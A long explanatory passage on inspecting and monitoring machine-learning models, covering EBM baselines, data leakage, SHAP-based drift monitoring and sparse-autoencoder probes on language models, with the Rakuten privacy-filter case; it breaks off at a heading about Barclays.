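The team first trains a glass-box model on the same records as the black box. Comparing the two shows how much accuracy depends on the choice between them, and it can reveal that the black box was set up badly. Nori and colleagues ran five methods with default settings on 284,807 records of possible credit fraud. Given pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate record, LightGBM ranked only 68.5% correctly, compared with 97.9% for logistic regression and 98.1% for XGBoost. A team that had trained only LightGBM might have concluded that fraud was hard to predict.

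Small datasets can't settle such comparisons. On heart disease records from 303 patients, the EBM scored 91.6% in that 2019 paper but 89.8% in Nori and colleagues' table on the package's page. Logistic regression scored 89.5% in the same table, with an error margin of 3 points.

PiML can train a baseline closer to the black box, an XGBoost model whose trees are at most two tests deep. Each path through such a tree tests at most two features, so PiML can rewrite the sum of the trees as curves and surfaces like those of an EBM. If an XGBoost model with trees seven tests deep performs hardly better, combinations of three or more features are adding little, and the lender can use the shallower, readable model instead.

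A baseline can also be very small. The imodels page shows a model for spinal injuries in the neck made of three small trees whose outputs are added together. A patient with focal neurological findings and altered mental status, but no neck pain and no high-risk diving accident, scores 0.427 + 0.048 − 0.008 = 0.467. The package's newer search for optimal trees has the same objective as GOSDT, and its developers report that it is sometimes more than 20 times faster than existing packages. That would remove much of the training time that Billa and colleagues measured.

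### Reading the curves

Next, someone who knows the subject reviews the baseline's curves. Ideally, they first write down what shape each curve should have, because people are good at inventing reasons for a curve once they have seen it. If part of a curve is surprising, they count the records behind it, as with the 21 Christchurch sites.

An odd pattern in the curves of an EBM baseline usually comes from the data, so a black box trained on the same data has probably learned it too. The curves describe only the baseline, but the team can check the black box by drawing its partial dependence plot for the same feature. If the two plots differ, correlated features or interactions may be the cause, and the team can then look at the individual lines that are averaged in the black box's plot.

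### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known fault exposed by a readable model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network ranked 86% of pairs of patients correctly, against 77% for logistic regression. But a method that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

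Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because, although they could have dealt with asthma separately, they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the network contained.

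Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a GAM that included pair terms, the design that the EBM implements. They had records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features, and about 11% of the patients had died. They trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GAM with pair terms | 85.8% |
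| GAM without pair terms | 85.4% |
| Boosted trees | 84.9% |
| Random forest | 84.6% |
| Logistic regression | 84.3% |

The most readable of the strong models was also the most accurate, by a small margin. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected this was also because these patients got care sooner or more aggressively.

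Accuracy on held-out data could not reveal the fault, because the held-out patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. Among 500 asthmatic patients in the test data, about 25 will have died, so a model that predicts a 5% risk will score better than one that predicts 20%. But if a hospital used the 5% prediction to send 500 such patients home, about 100 would die. A larger test set from the same hospitals would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

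The case is strong evidence for inspecting a model before release, but weaker evidence that the released model has to be a glass box. A team that checked asthma could have seen how the neural network treated it by using a partial dependence plot or SHAP values. The GAM is easier to repair, because a team can set the asthma term to zero or have doctors redraw it. If the team deletes the asthma column and retrains instead, the model may learn the same pattern from chronic lung disease or another related column, where it is harder to find.

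Both approaches also need a reader who knows that the pattern is wrong. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia. A misleading pattern that agreed with what doctors expected would probably go unnoticed.

### Leakage and stand-in features

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the outcome that won't be available when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a lender's records include the number of calls each borrower received from its collections department. Staff make those calls after a borrower misses a payment, so the number predicts default almost perfectly in old records but is zero for every new applicant. The model will look excellent in testing but fail in use. The word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup data caused a similar problem, since it revealed where a message came from, not what it was about.

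A leak often shows up as a feature that predicts the outcome far too well. A team can train a model on each column alone and investigate any column that does nearly as well as the full model. It can also look for an abrupt change in a feature's curve, or a large score for missing values, which may mean that clerks fill in the field only for certain outcomes. To settle whether a feature leaks, the team usually has to look outside the toolkit and check when someone entered each value. A weak leak may not stand out at all, so it is worth checking the entry dates for every important column.

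Some leaks involve rows instead of columns. If one borrower has five loans, three in the training data and two in the test data, a flexible model can recognise the borrower. Explanation tools don't check the split for this problem. Keeping all of a borrower's loans in the same set prevents the leak.

A stand-in feature is available at the right time but predicts the outcome because of something else it is related to. Asthma stood in for fast treatment, and a postcode can stand in for race. A team can look for stand-ins for a sensitive attribute by training an EBM to predict that attribute from the model's other features. If the EBM ranks 85% of pairs correctly, the features contain most of what a model would need to treat the groups differently, and the EBM's curves show which features help predict the attribute. This only shows that the black box could use the stand-ins. To find out how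 it treats the groups, the team has to compare its approvals and errors across them, which PiML, DALEX and Microsoft's toolbox all support.

When the team removes a stand-in, related features can take its place, as with asthma, so the team has to retrain the model and repeat the comparison after each removal.

### Groups with high error

A model's overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate in one group. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 400 of the 10,000 cases are borrowers with short credit histories and the model gets 120 of them wrong, the error rate for that group is 30%. Yet leaving the group out would lower the overall rate only to 9.2%.

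PiML searches for weak spots by cutting the features into ranges and reporting those where the errors are large. The imodels package instead fits a readable model that predicts when the black box is wrong. If that model is a small tree, it might identify a group such as "less than two years of history and credit use above 80%". In LIT and Microsoft's toolbox, people explore such groups on screen.

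A search through many groups will find some that look bad only by chance. If a team uses the usual 5% significance threshold to test 200 groups that are no worse than average, about ten will still look significantly worse. Any group the search finds needs a second test on records not used in the search.

Comparing the black box with the EBM baseline can help explain why it does badly on borrowers with short histories. If the EBM does just as badly, the data probably contain too little about these borrowers, and a better algorithm won't help. If only the black box does badly, it may have memorised chance patterns. PiML's overfitting test checks for this by finding regions where a model does much better on training data than on test data.

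PiML also adds noise to the inputs to see how quickly performance falls, and tests the model on data unlike its training data. It measures uncertainty with split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts how much money a lender will lose on each defaulted loan. The team holds back 1,000 past defaults and finds that 900 of the predictions are within $1,500 of the actual loss. It can then give new predictions a margin of $1,500 either way and expect the actual loss to fall within it about 90% of the time, as long as new defaults resemble the old ones. The 90% is an average, so losses for borrowers with short histories could fall outside the margin far more often.

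### Single predictions

Reviewers learn more by starting with confident mistakes, applicants near the cutoff, and cases on which the baseline and the black box disagree than by reading a random handful of explanations, most of which will concern easy cases. For each case, a reviewer can use SHAP or LIME to choose which features to examine, then change those features and rerun the model. LIT has an editor for this and shows the original and altered cases side by side.

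When a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, the error is sometimes in the records, so the original file is worth checking. For neural networks, Captum can also estimate which training examples most influenced a prediction, which may help the reviewer find a batch of mislabelled cases.

Captum also reports an error check for its integrated gradients method, which moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how the output responds to each feature. The features' shares should add up to the whole change in output. In the toy example on PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the shares are −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, and their sum matches the change of −3.15 to within a millionth. A large gap between the sum and the change means that the method needs more steps. The check doesn't test whether the baseline was a sensible comparison.

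### Writing it down for validators

Validators need to be able to repeat the inspection and see what the team did about each problem. A lender's record might include entries like these, which are invented:

| Finding | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collections calls alone rank 97% of pairs | Staff log calls only after a missed payment | Remove the column and retrain |
| Risk falls for incomes below $15,000 | 31 applicants, most with a guarantor | Add a guarantor column; review the curve again |
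| 30% error for short credit histories | Second sample gives 28%; the EBM gives 29% | Send these applicants to a loan officer |

The record should also specify everything that could change the results: the data, the split, the random seeds, the settings and the package versions. For SHAP, that includes the background data. The package may use only a sample of the background data it receives, and it began logging a message about this only in version 0.52.0. Without this record, two analysts could give SHAP the same file and compare the same applicant with different people.

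The record should also include searches that found nothing, because a validator will interpret one reported group differently if they know the team tested 200.

### What the toolkits cannot find

The toolkits work from a model and a table of data, so they can't examine cases missing from the table. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose it lent to only 200 of 5,000 applicants who had no credit history, and loan officers picked those 200 because each had a firm job offer. If nobody recorded the job offers, people with no history will look safe in the data. Every test on held-out borrowers will give the same result, and the model may then approve the kind of applicant the officers used to turn away. To learn about those people, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of them or get their repayment records from elsewhere.

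Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Scattered mistakes may show up as odd cases, but a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a real pattern. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, a model that predicts rearrest can seem accurate while misjudging who commits crimes. The error rates, curves and attributions all depend on the recorded arrests being correct.

Other harms arise after the prediction. A refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender, and an alarm for one patient may take a nurse away from another. Neither event appears in the data, so a model can pass every test and still leave people worse off. Microsoft's toolbox includes causal analysis, which estimates from past records how changing a feature would affect the outcome. But these estimates generally depend on the records containing whatever influenced both the feature and the outcome.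 In a pneumonia dataset with no column for the speed or intensity of treatment, causal analysis could also make asthma appear to protect patients.

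## What can the tools show once a model is running?

Once a model is making live decisions, new cases arrive every day, but their outcomes come much later. The outcome in the FICO data covers two years of payments, so a lender can't fully check the decisions it makes this January until two years later. A lender that grants 10,000 loans a year will have made about 20,000 before it has complete results for the first.

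A drop in accuracy therefore shows up late. Missed payments give an earlier hint, but for the first few months the lender has only the applications and the model's predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) calls checking a model at this stage "unsupervised monitoring".

### What can drift

Drift can affect the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. In this invented example, heavy users are borrowers who use more than 60% of their available credit:

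| | Share who are heavy users | Heavy users who default | Others who default | All who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 33% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Inputs change | 50% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Outcomes change | 36% | 37% | 17% | 24% |
| Relation changes | 33% | 30% | 12% | 18% |

When only the inputs change, the lender gets more heavy users, but each is as risky as before, so the model's estimates are still right. When the relation changes, as it might in a recession, the borrowers look the same as before, but every estimate is too low. In the row for outcomes, defaults become twice as common while defaulters and reliable payers each look the way they used to, so everyone's odds of default rise by the same factor, about 2.3.

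### Comparing live attributions with stored ones

A team can compare each feature's live values with its values in the training data. But a large change in a feature the model barely uses may matter less than a small change in an important one. Attribution monitoring accounts for this by tracking SHAP values. The team calculates them for a sample of the training data and stores the average of their absolute values for each feature. It repeats the calculation on live cases every day or week, and the software sends an alert when the averages differ too much. According to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), such a difference can be an early signal of falling accuracy, without the expense of collecting outcomes.

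*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an incident at Google in October 2019. An engineer on a system that recommended content to billions of users got an alert that one feature had suddenly become less important. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team produced the feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases. The engineer quickly retrained the model, two other features took over from the missing one, and accuracy recovered.

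Google published this account to promote a monitoring product. A simple count of missing values would probably have revealed the gap too, but the attributions also showed that the gap mattered, which is useful in a large system where many features may have gaps. Later research has mostly tested attribution monitoring on historical or artificially altered data, so an incident from a live system is unusual.

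### A score for changes in rank

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists one measure of attribution drift, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which search engineers use to judge rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

NDCG = DCG / iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is that feature's attribution in the training data. iDCG is the same sum with the features in their training order, which gives the highest possible total. A score of 1 means the order hasn't changed, and AWS's service raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

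Suppose a lender's model has three features with training attributions of 0.50 for credit use, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for length of history. In the live data, credit use and income swap places:

| Place | Divide by | Training order | Live order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Credit use: 0.500 | Income: 0.300 |
| 2 | 1.585 | Income: 0.189 | Credit use: 0.315 |
| 3 | 2 | History: 0.100 | History: 0.100 |
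| Total | | 0.789 | 0.715 |

The score is 0.715 / 0.789, or 0.91, so the two most important features have swapped places without setting off an alert. If credit use had swapped with length of history instead, the score would have been 0.81 and the lender would have received an alert.

The formula uses the live attributions only to rank the features. If the attribution for credit use fell from 0.50 to 0.31 but stayed just ahead of income, the score would still be 1. The Google service that Taly and Sato describe would register this fall, because it compares the average size of each feature's attributions. AWS's alerts contain only the combined score, according to its *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, so the team has to work out which feature's attribution changed.

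These services are also still changing. AWS closed its monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS tells teams to run the open-source SHAP library on a schedule instead. Microsoft labels its attribution monitoring a preview and doesn't recommend previews for production. The newest version of Google's service, which tracks SHAP values, is also a preview, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*.

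An average can also stay the same while the attributions behind it change. If every applicant has an attribution of 0.5 for credit use, and later half have 0 and half have 1.0, the average is still 0.5. Mougan Navarro's detector compares whole distributions by training a classifier to tell the attributions of new cases from those of training cases. If the classifier correctly ranks about 50% of pairs of one new case and one training case, it does no better than chance. A much higher figure indicates what Mougan Navarro calls an explanation shift. On synthetic and real data, the detector was more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods that monitor the data directly. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) objects that it is still unclear when changes in attributions reliably indicate a loss of accuracy.

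### Faults in a hospital model

Once outcomes are known, attributions can help explain the model's errors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) applies SHAP to a model's squared error instead of its prediction, so a positive contribution means that a feature made the prediction worse. Suppose an operation takes 110 minutes, and the model predicts 80 minutes with a reference room filled in and 100 with the actual room. Knowing the room cuts the squared error from 900 to 100, so its contribution is −800. If someone mislabels the room and the prediction becomes 60, the squared error rises to 2,500 and the contribution becomes +1,600.

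Lundberg and colleagues tested this on 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals, with 2,185 features. They trained boosted trees on the first year of records and ran them on the next three years as if the model were live. Two thirds of the way through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, because only a small share of procedures took place in those rooms. But the feature for room 6 clearly went from reducing the error to increasing it.

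The same plots revealed two real problems that nobody had noticed. The error due to the general anaesthesia feature spiked soon after the simulated release, because the records system at one hospital had stopped filling in the type of anaesthesia automatically and left the field blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly, as a feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, went from reducing the error to increasing it. The hospital had started using a faster catheter that freezes tissue, the older burning catheters had improved, and specialist staff had shortened the preparation, so the procedures took less time than in the model's training data.

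A count of blank fields could have detected the anaesthesia fault, but it would not have detected the faster ablations, because the recorded procedure was still the same and only its relation to the outcome had changed.

This method suits hospitals because they learn how long an operation took on the day it happens, whereas a lender would have to wait up to two years for an outcome. It could also suit supply chains, where forecasters often learn the actual demand soon after making a forecast. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP values identified the causes of drift in supply chain forecasts and guided repairs better than errors alone.

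### Silent failures

SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs. If a recession changes who repays loans but not who applies for them, a lending model's SHAP values will look the same as before, even though its predictions of default risk are too low. No attribution monitor can detect this without data on who repaid.

Attributions can also miss a harmful change in the inputs. In an example from Taly and Sato, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. The second feature is 0 throughout the training data, so a model that copies the first feature is always right. If the second feature then becomes 1 in every case, the model is always wrong, but its attributions don't change because it never used that feature. An ordinary check of the inputs would catch the change immediately, so Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

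In a model that only adds up the contributions of individual features, such as an EBM without pair terms, attributions also don't show changes in which feature values occur together. For example, heavy credit use and short histories might each be as common as before but now occur in the same people. Each feature's average attribution stays the same, while more applicants get very high risk scores. Monitoring the predictions would reveal this.

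Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, show that attributions can also look stable while a model becomes much harsher. They added strong noise to the age and race columns of COMPAS test data and ran an unchanged random forest on the result. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model flagged:

| | Protected group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| False positives before | 37.8% | 10.2% |
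| False positives after | 70.4% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy before | 63.9% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy after | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The SHAP rankings stayed largely stable, and age was not among the top five features before or after the noise was added. One likely reason is that ranking features by average attribution size leaves out the direction of an effect and the people it applies to. If noise pushes many people just over the cutoff, false positives can rise a lot while average attributions barely change. The noise was artificial and severe, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common.

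The study's most realistic test used household spending data from 2017 to 2019 for training and data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, for testing. The share of pairs that a random forest ranked correctly fell from 85.9% to 84.5%, while its five most important features, as ranked by SHAP, kept the same order. An XGBoost model fell from 85.6% to 82.9%, and only two of its top five features kept their places. The SHAP rankings therefore gave a warning of the decline in the XGBoost model but not in the random forest.

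### False alarms

Many changes in attributions are harmless. More students may apply for loans every September, which changes the average attribution for length of credit history even if the model scores students correctly. A monitor that checks many features will also raise some false alarms by chance. If a lender tests 23 features every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 84 false alarms a year. Microsoft recommends that people who know the model choose the thresholds, to avoid alert fatigue.

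Zafar and colleagues' own system shows how hard this is. It combines SHAP with a drift detector, an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence, and a small decision tree that imitates the model. It flags the model for an audit if any of these changes enough, which happened in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model they tested. In one combination, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%, but the imitation trees from before and after shared just two of their top five features. The researchers concede that they did not test for false alarms, so it is unclear whether the system can distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift.

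A team can choose a better threshold by running the monitor on past periods when the model worked well. If the NDCG score never fell below 0.97 in those periods, a threshold of 0.90 is probably too lax. If it often fell to 0.88, the same threshold would produce frequent false alarms.

### What live explanations cost

An EBM's attributions take no extra calculation because they are the numbers it adds up to make each prediction. They are also easy to monitor, because the model's tables stay fixed until the next retraining. If the average attribution changes, more people now fall into certain rows of those tables, and the team can see which ones.

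For boosted trees, TreeSHAP is usually fast enough. Lundberg's team reported a time of 0.08 seconds per explanation for a model of 1,000 trees. At that speed, a million explanations would take about 22 hours on one processor, but 10,000 would take about 13 minutes. Monitoring can run overnight on a sample, so it need not delay decisions. However, small samples reveal little about small groups. If 4% of applicants have short histories, a sample of 100 will include about four of them.

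Tabular foundation models take much longer to explain. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, explained 50 predictions on each of 14 datasets. Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds per dataset on average, or about 12 seconds per prediction. Three slow datasets account for almost 90% of the total time, and the median dataset took under two minutes. Their own model, ShapPFN, took 0.06 seconds to produce both the predictions and the explanations.

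ShapPFN outputs a base value and one contribution per feature, and its prediction is their sum. During training, the developers hide random groups of features by filling in values from other rows, and penalise the network when the remaining features' contributions don't add up to its average prediction. The contributions matched Kernel SHAP's values with an R² of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the penalty, R² was 0.179, so contributions that add up to the prediction are not necessarily good SHAP values. People can't look up ShapPFN's contributions on a curve, as they can with an EBM's.

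ShapPFN is fast, but it is less accurate than the best foundation models. Across a larger set of datasets, it ranked 84.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.2% for TabPFN v2. Newer models have since overtaken TabPFN v2 by a wide margin. ShapPFN also explains only its own predictions, so it can't speed up explanations of a stronger model.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions from inputs and predictions alone, without running the model. This could help an outside auditor who has no access to the model. But different models can make the same predictions and have different SHAP values, so the method estimates the values typical for such data and is a poor way for a team to look for a fault in its own model.

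Storing attributions is usually cheap. At four bytes per number, 23 attributions for each of a million daily predictions take up about 34 gigabytes a year. With the hospital model's 2,185 features, the total would be about 3.2 terabytes.

Keeping track of versions is harder. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) shows that attributions can change considerably as a model learns from new data, and points out that recalculating all the old ones is usually infeasible. A team therefore needs to store each explanation with the model version and SHAP settings that produced it. After retraining, the team also needs a new baseline, or the monitor may flag changes caused by the new model as drift. For a foundation model, the version also includes the past cases supplied as examples.

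### After an alert

For every model, the first step is to find out whether the data or the software changed. The team can rerun some stored applications through the live system. If the same model version gives different scores, something in the software has changed. If the scores match, the team can look at where the new data came from. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists common causes, including new data sources, changes in logging, seasonal behaviour and updates to another model that supplies a feature.

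The best fix for a broken feature is to repair its source. In the meantime, a team with boosted trees can retrain without the feature if it still has the old training data. It then has to inspect the new model, since other features will take over, as they did at Google. A team with an EBM can set the feature's curve and pair terms to zero, which gives everyone the average contribution. This takes minutes and leaves the other terms unchanged, but the model loses whatever the feature contributed. A team with a foundation model can delete the column from both the past and new cases without any training, but every prediction may change.

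Retraining can't fix a changed relation until new outcomes arrive, because a model retrained on old loans would learn the old relation again. Until then, a lender that suspects a recession can raise its approval standards, send more cases to loan officers, or use early missed payments as a provisional outcome. If defaults have doubled in the way the table's outcomes row describes, a team with an EBM can add 0.84 to the intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds of default by 2.3. A team with boosted trees can make the same correction to the model's final score. If the relation has changed for only one feature, as with the ablation procedures, the EBM's owner can adjust that feature's curve using a modest number of recent cases. A boosted model has no single curve to adjust, so its owner will usually have to retrain it or add a separate correction.

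Repairing the model doesn't help applicants the lender has already refused. If the lender has stored the applications and model versions, it can correct the faulty values, rescore everyone who applied during the affected period, and reopen the decisions that change.

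## Can a team see inside a language model in production?

The models in the previous sections take tables with meaningful columns as input, while a language model takes text. Its software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

An EBM can't do this job because it needs features whose effects people can draw as curves, and words don't have fixed effects. "Bank" suggests money after "savings" and water after "river", and a "not" twenty words earlier can reverse a sentence's meaning. Pair terms don't help much, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs and meaning often depends on dozens of tokens at once. A short list of rules fails for the same reason. Even the companies that build language models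 can't fully explain them. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### What access allows

A team that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and save the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes between input and output. Most tools for looking inside a language model start from these activations. A customer of a hosted model gets back text and sometimes token probabilities, but usually no activations. The customer can still change one detail of a prompt, rerun the model and compare the answers, as with any other black box.

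Saving activations from a very large model takes some engineering. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens (about half the length of English Wikipedia) took up about 33 terabytes. A machine with eight graphics processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten of them needed about six hours. For smaller models, tens of millions of tokens can be enough.

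A customer of a hosted model can also run a small open model alongside it, send both the same messages, and inspect the small one. This can reveal what is in the messages, but not what the hosted model does with them.

### From activations to internal features

As a language model processes a message, each layer produces a list of numbers, h, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, each h has 4,096 numbers.

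A probe is a small classifier that takes h as its input. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability, as the EBM's software does with log-odds. To train a probe that detects people's names, a team runs the language model on text in which every name is labeled, saves h for each token, and fits w and b without changing the language model.

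This probe is ordinary logistic regression, so anyone can follow its arithmetic. But its inputs are as uninformative as the features named V7 and V12 in the first section. A single number in h can mix several kinds of information, as *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) explains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It computes

z = TopK(W h)

where W is a large table of learned weights and TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is an internal feature. Suppose the token is "Honda", which is both a surname and a company, and h has only three numbers: 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5. An invented SAE with four internal features and k = 2 gives:

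| Internal feature | Calculation | W h | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0.8 + 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Street addresses | −0.2 + 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Companies | 0.8 + 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite requests | −0.8 − 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

A probe can take z as its input instead of h. If a probe for personal names calculates its score as 2 × surnames − 1 × companies − 1, "Honda" scores 0.6, which is a probability of 65%. A reviewer can see that the surname feature raised the score and the company feature lowered it.

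To train an SAE, developers add a second table of weights that rebuilds h from z, and adjust both tables until the rebuilt list is close to the original. They don't choose the concepts in advance. Because only a few internal features can be active at once, each one tends to specialise. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. The label is a guess from examples, so it can be wrong or too narrow.

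Some researchers doubt that the separation is necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped develop the view that neural networks are tangled black boxes, but he now thinks most individual neurons are readable, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect an applicant's sex from a loan conversation even if the model would give a man and a woman the same answer. To test whether the model uses the information, a team has to change the activations or the text and see whether the answer changes.

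### Rakuten's privacy filter

The best-documented commercial use of SAEs is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Its customers write to an AI agent in English and Japanese, and some messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove this personal data before passing the messages on. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and missing an item was worse than raising a false alarm. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system the two companies built in 2025.

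Llama 3.1 8B runs as a "sidecar", a separate small model next to the one that answers the customer. The software cuts each message into sections of up to 128 tokens, runs the sidecar on them and takes h, a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, from a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns h into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active. A random forest then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

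The developers couldn't train the probes on real customers' data, so they used messages written by a language model. They tested the probes on similar synthetic messages, on a mixture adjusted to look more like real traffic, and on real Rakuten messages, which varied more in length and format. Probes that used the raw activations got much worse on the real messages. The SAE probe's performance dropped considerably less, and it found more of the personal data than any other probe.

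Goodfire also prompted language models to do the task directly, a common approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". It compared the results by F1, which combines the share of personal data found with the share of flags that are right. A detector that finds half the items and is right about half its flags has an F1 of 50%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted, while the SAE probe on the same model scored 96%, so the activations evidently contained information that prompting didn't bring out. Goodfire doesn't say which test messages produced these two figures, so they may not describe performance on real traffic.

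Larger models did better as judges but cost more. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably to the probe. Goodfire's customer page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the range as 15 to 500 times cheaper. Both judges are 2025 models, so a team choosing today would have to redo the comparison with current prices.

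The harder comparison for the SAE probe was with DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than the sidecar. The developers had fine-tuned DeBERTa's weights for this task. DeBERTa matched the probe when they had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking half of an item was enough. A lender or shop that needs one fixed filter could reasonably fine-tune a small model instead of using an SAE. Goodfire concedes that probes are the wrong choice in some settings.

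Goodfire argues for them on the grounds that a team can add more once the sidecar is running. A new probe for, say, medical information costs almost nothing extra and leaves the existing probes unchanged, whereas retraining a fine-tuned model can damage what it already does well. Goodfire also argues that a team can read the SAE's internal features to check that the probe isn't relying on a chance pattern in the training data. That is plausible, but Goodfire didn't publish its results on how readable the features were. The random forest is also a black box by the standards of the first section, even if all its inputs are clearly labeled.

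Rakuten's decision to use the filter is evidence that the method is practical. However, the performance figures come from a company that sells the platform behind the filter, and Rakuten employees are among the co-authors. The filter uses the internals of one model to classify text on its way to another, so it doesn't inspect the model that answers customers.

### Do sparse autoencoders improve on plain probes?

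The Rakuten result surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found the opposite. The software computes z from h, so z can't contain information that h lacks. An SAE probe can outperform a probe on h only if z makes the relevant pattern easier to learn from limited or unrepresentative examples. TopK also discards information, which puts the SAE probe at a disadvantage.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page. For each task, they picked up to 128 internal features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with others that applied five methods, including logistic regression and XGBoost, to the raw activations.

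They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the existing choice of probes improved results. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on test data. With plenty of clean examples, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were few or one class was rare. With mislabelled examples, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on raw activations.

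SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. Researchers trained one probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested it on sentences in another language. Its eight internal features included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 2.4 percentage points. The features' labels made this fault easy to find, which is an advantage of SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights into faulty datasets from simpler methods.

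Goodfire cites two other 2025 studies in which SAE probes coped worse with unfamiliar data, and offers four possible reasons for its own result:

- The step from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests.
- Its SAE had only 8 internal features for each number in h, where most earlier ones had 32. A very large SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, and a small training set won't cover them all.
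- Rakuten's task was to label individual tokens, while earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

Goodfire's other experiments fit the language explanation best. On synthetic data like the training data, SAE probes beat plain ones in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English. These tests involved no shift to real data, so that shift can't be the whole explanation. Nor can the SAE's small size, because the Japanese-only SAE had 32 internal features per number and its probes still beat plain ones. But the Japanese-only experiment also used a different version of Llama, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language.

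These studies covered different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A team considering an SAE probe should also train a plain probe and compare the two on data as close to live traffic as possible. The plain probe takes little extra work because it uses the same activations.

### Barclays and the next action of an agent

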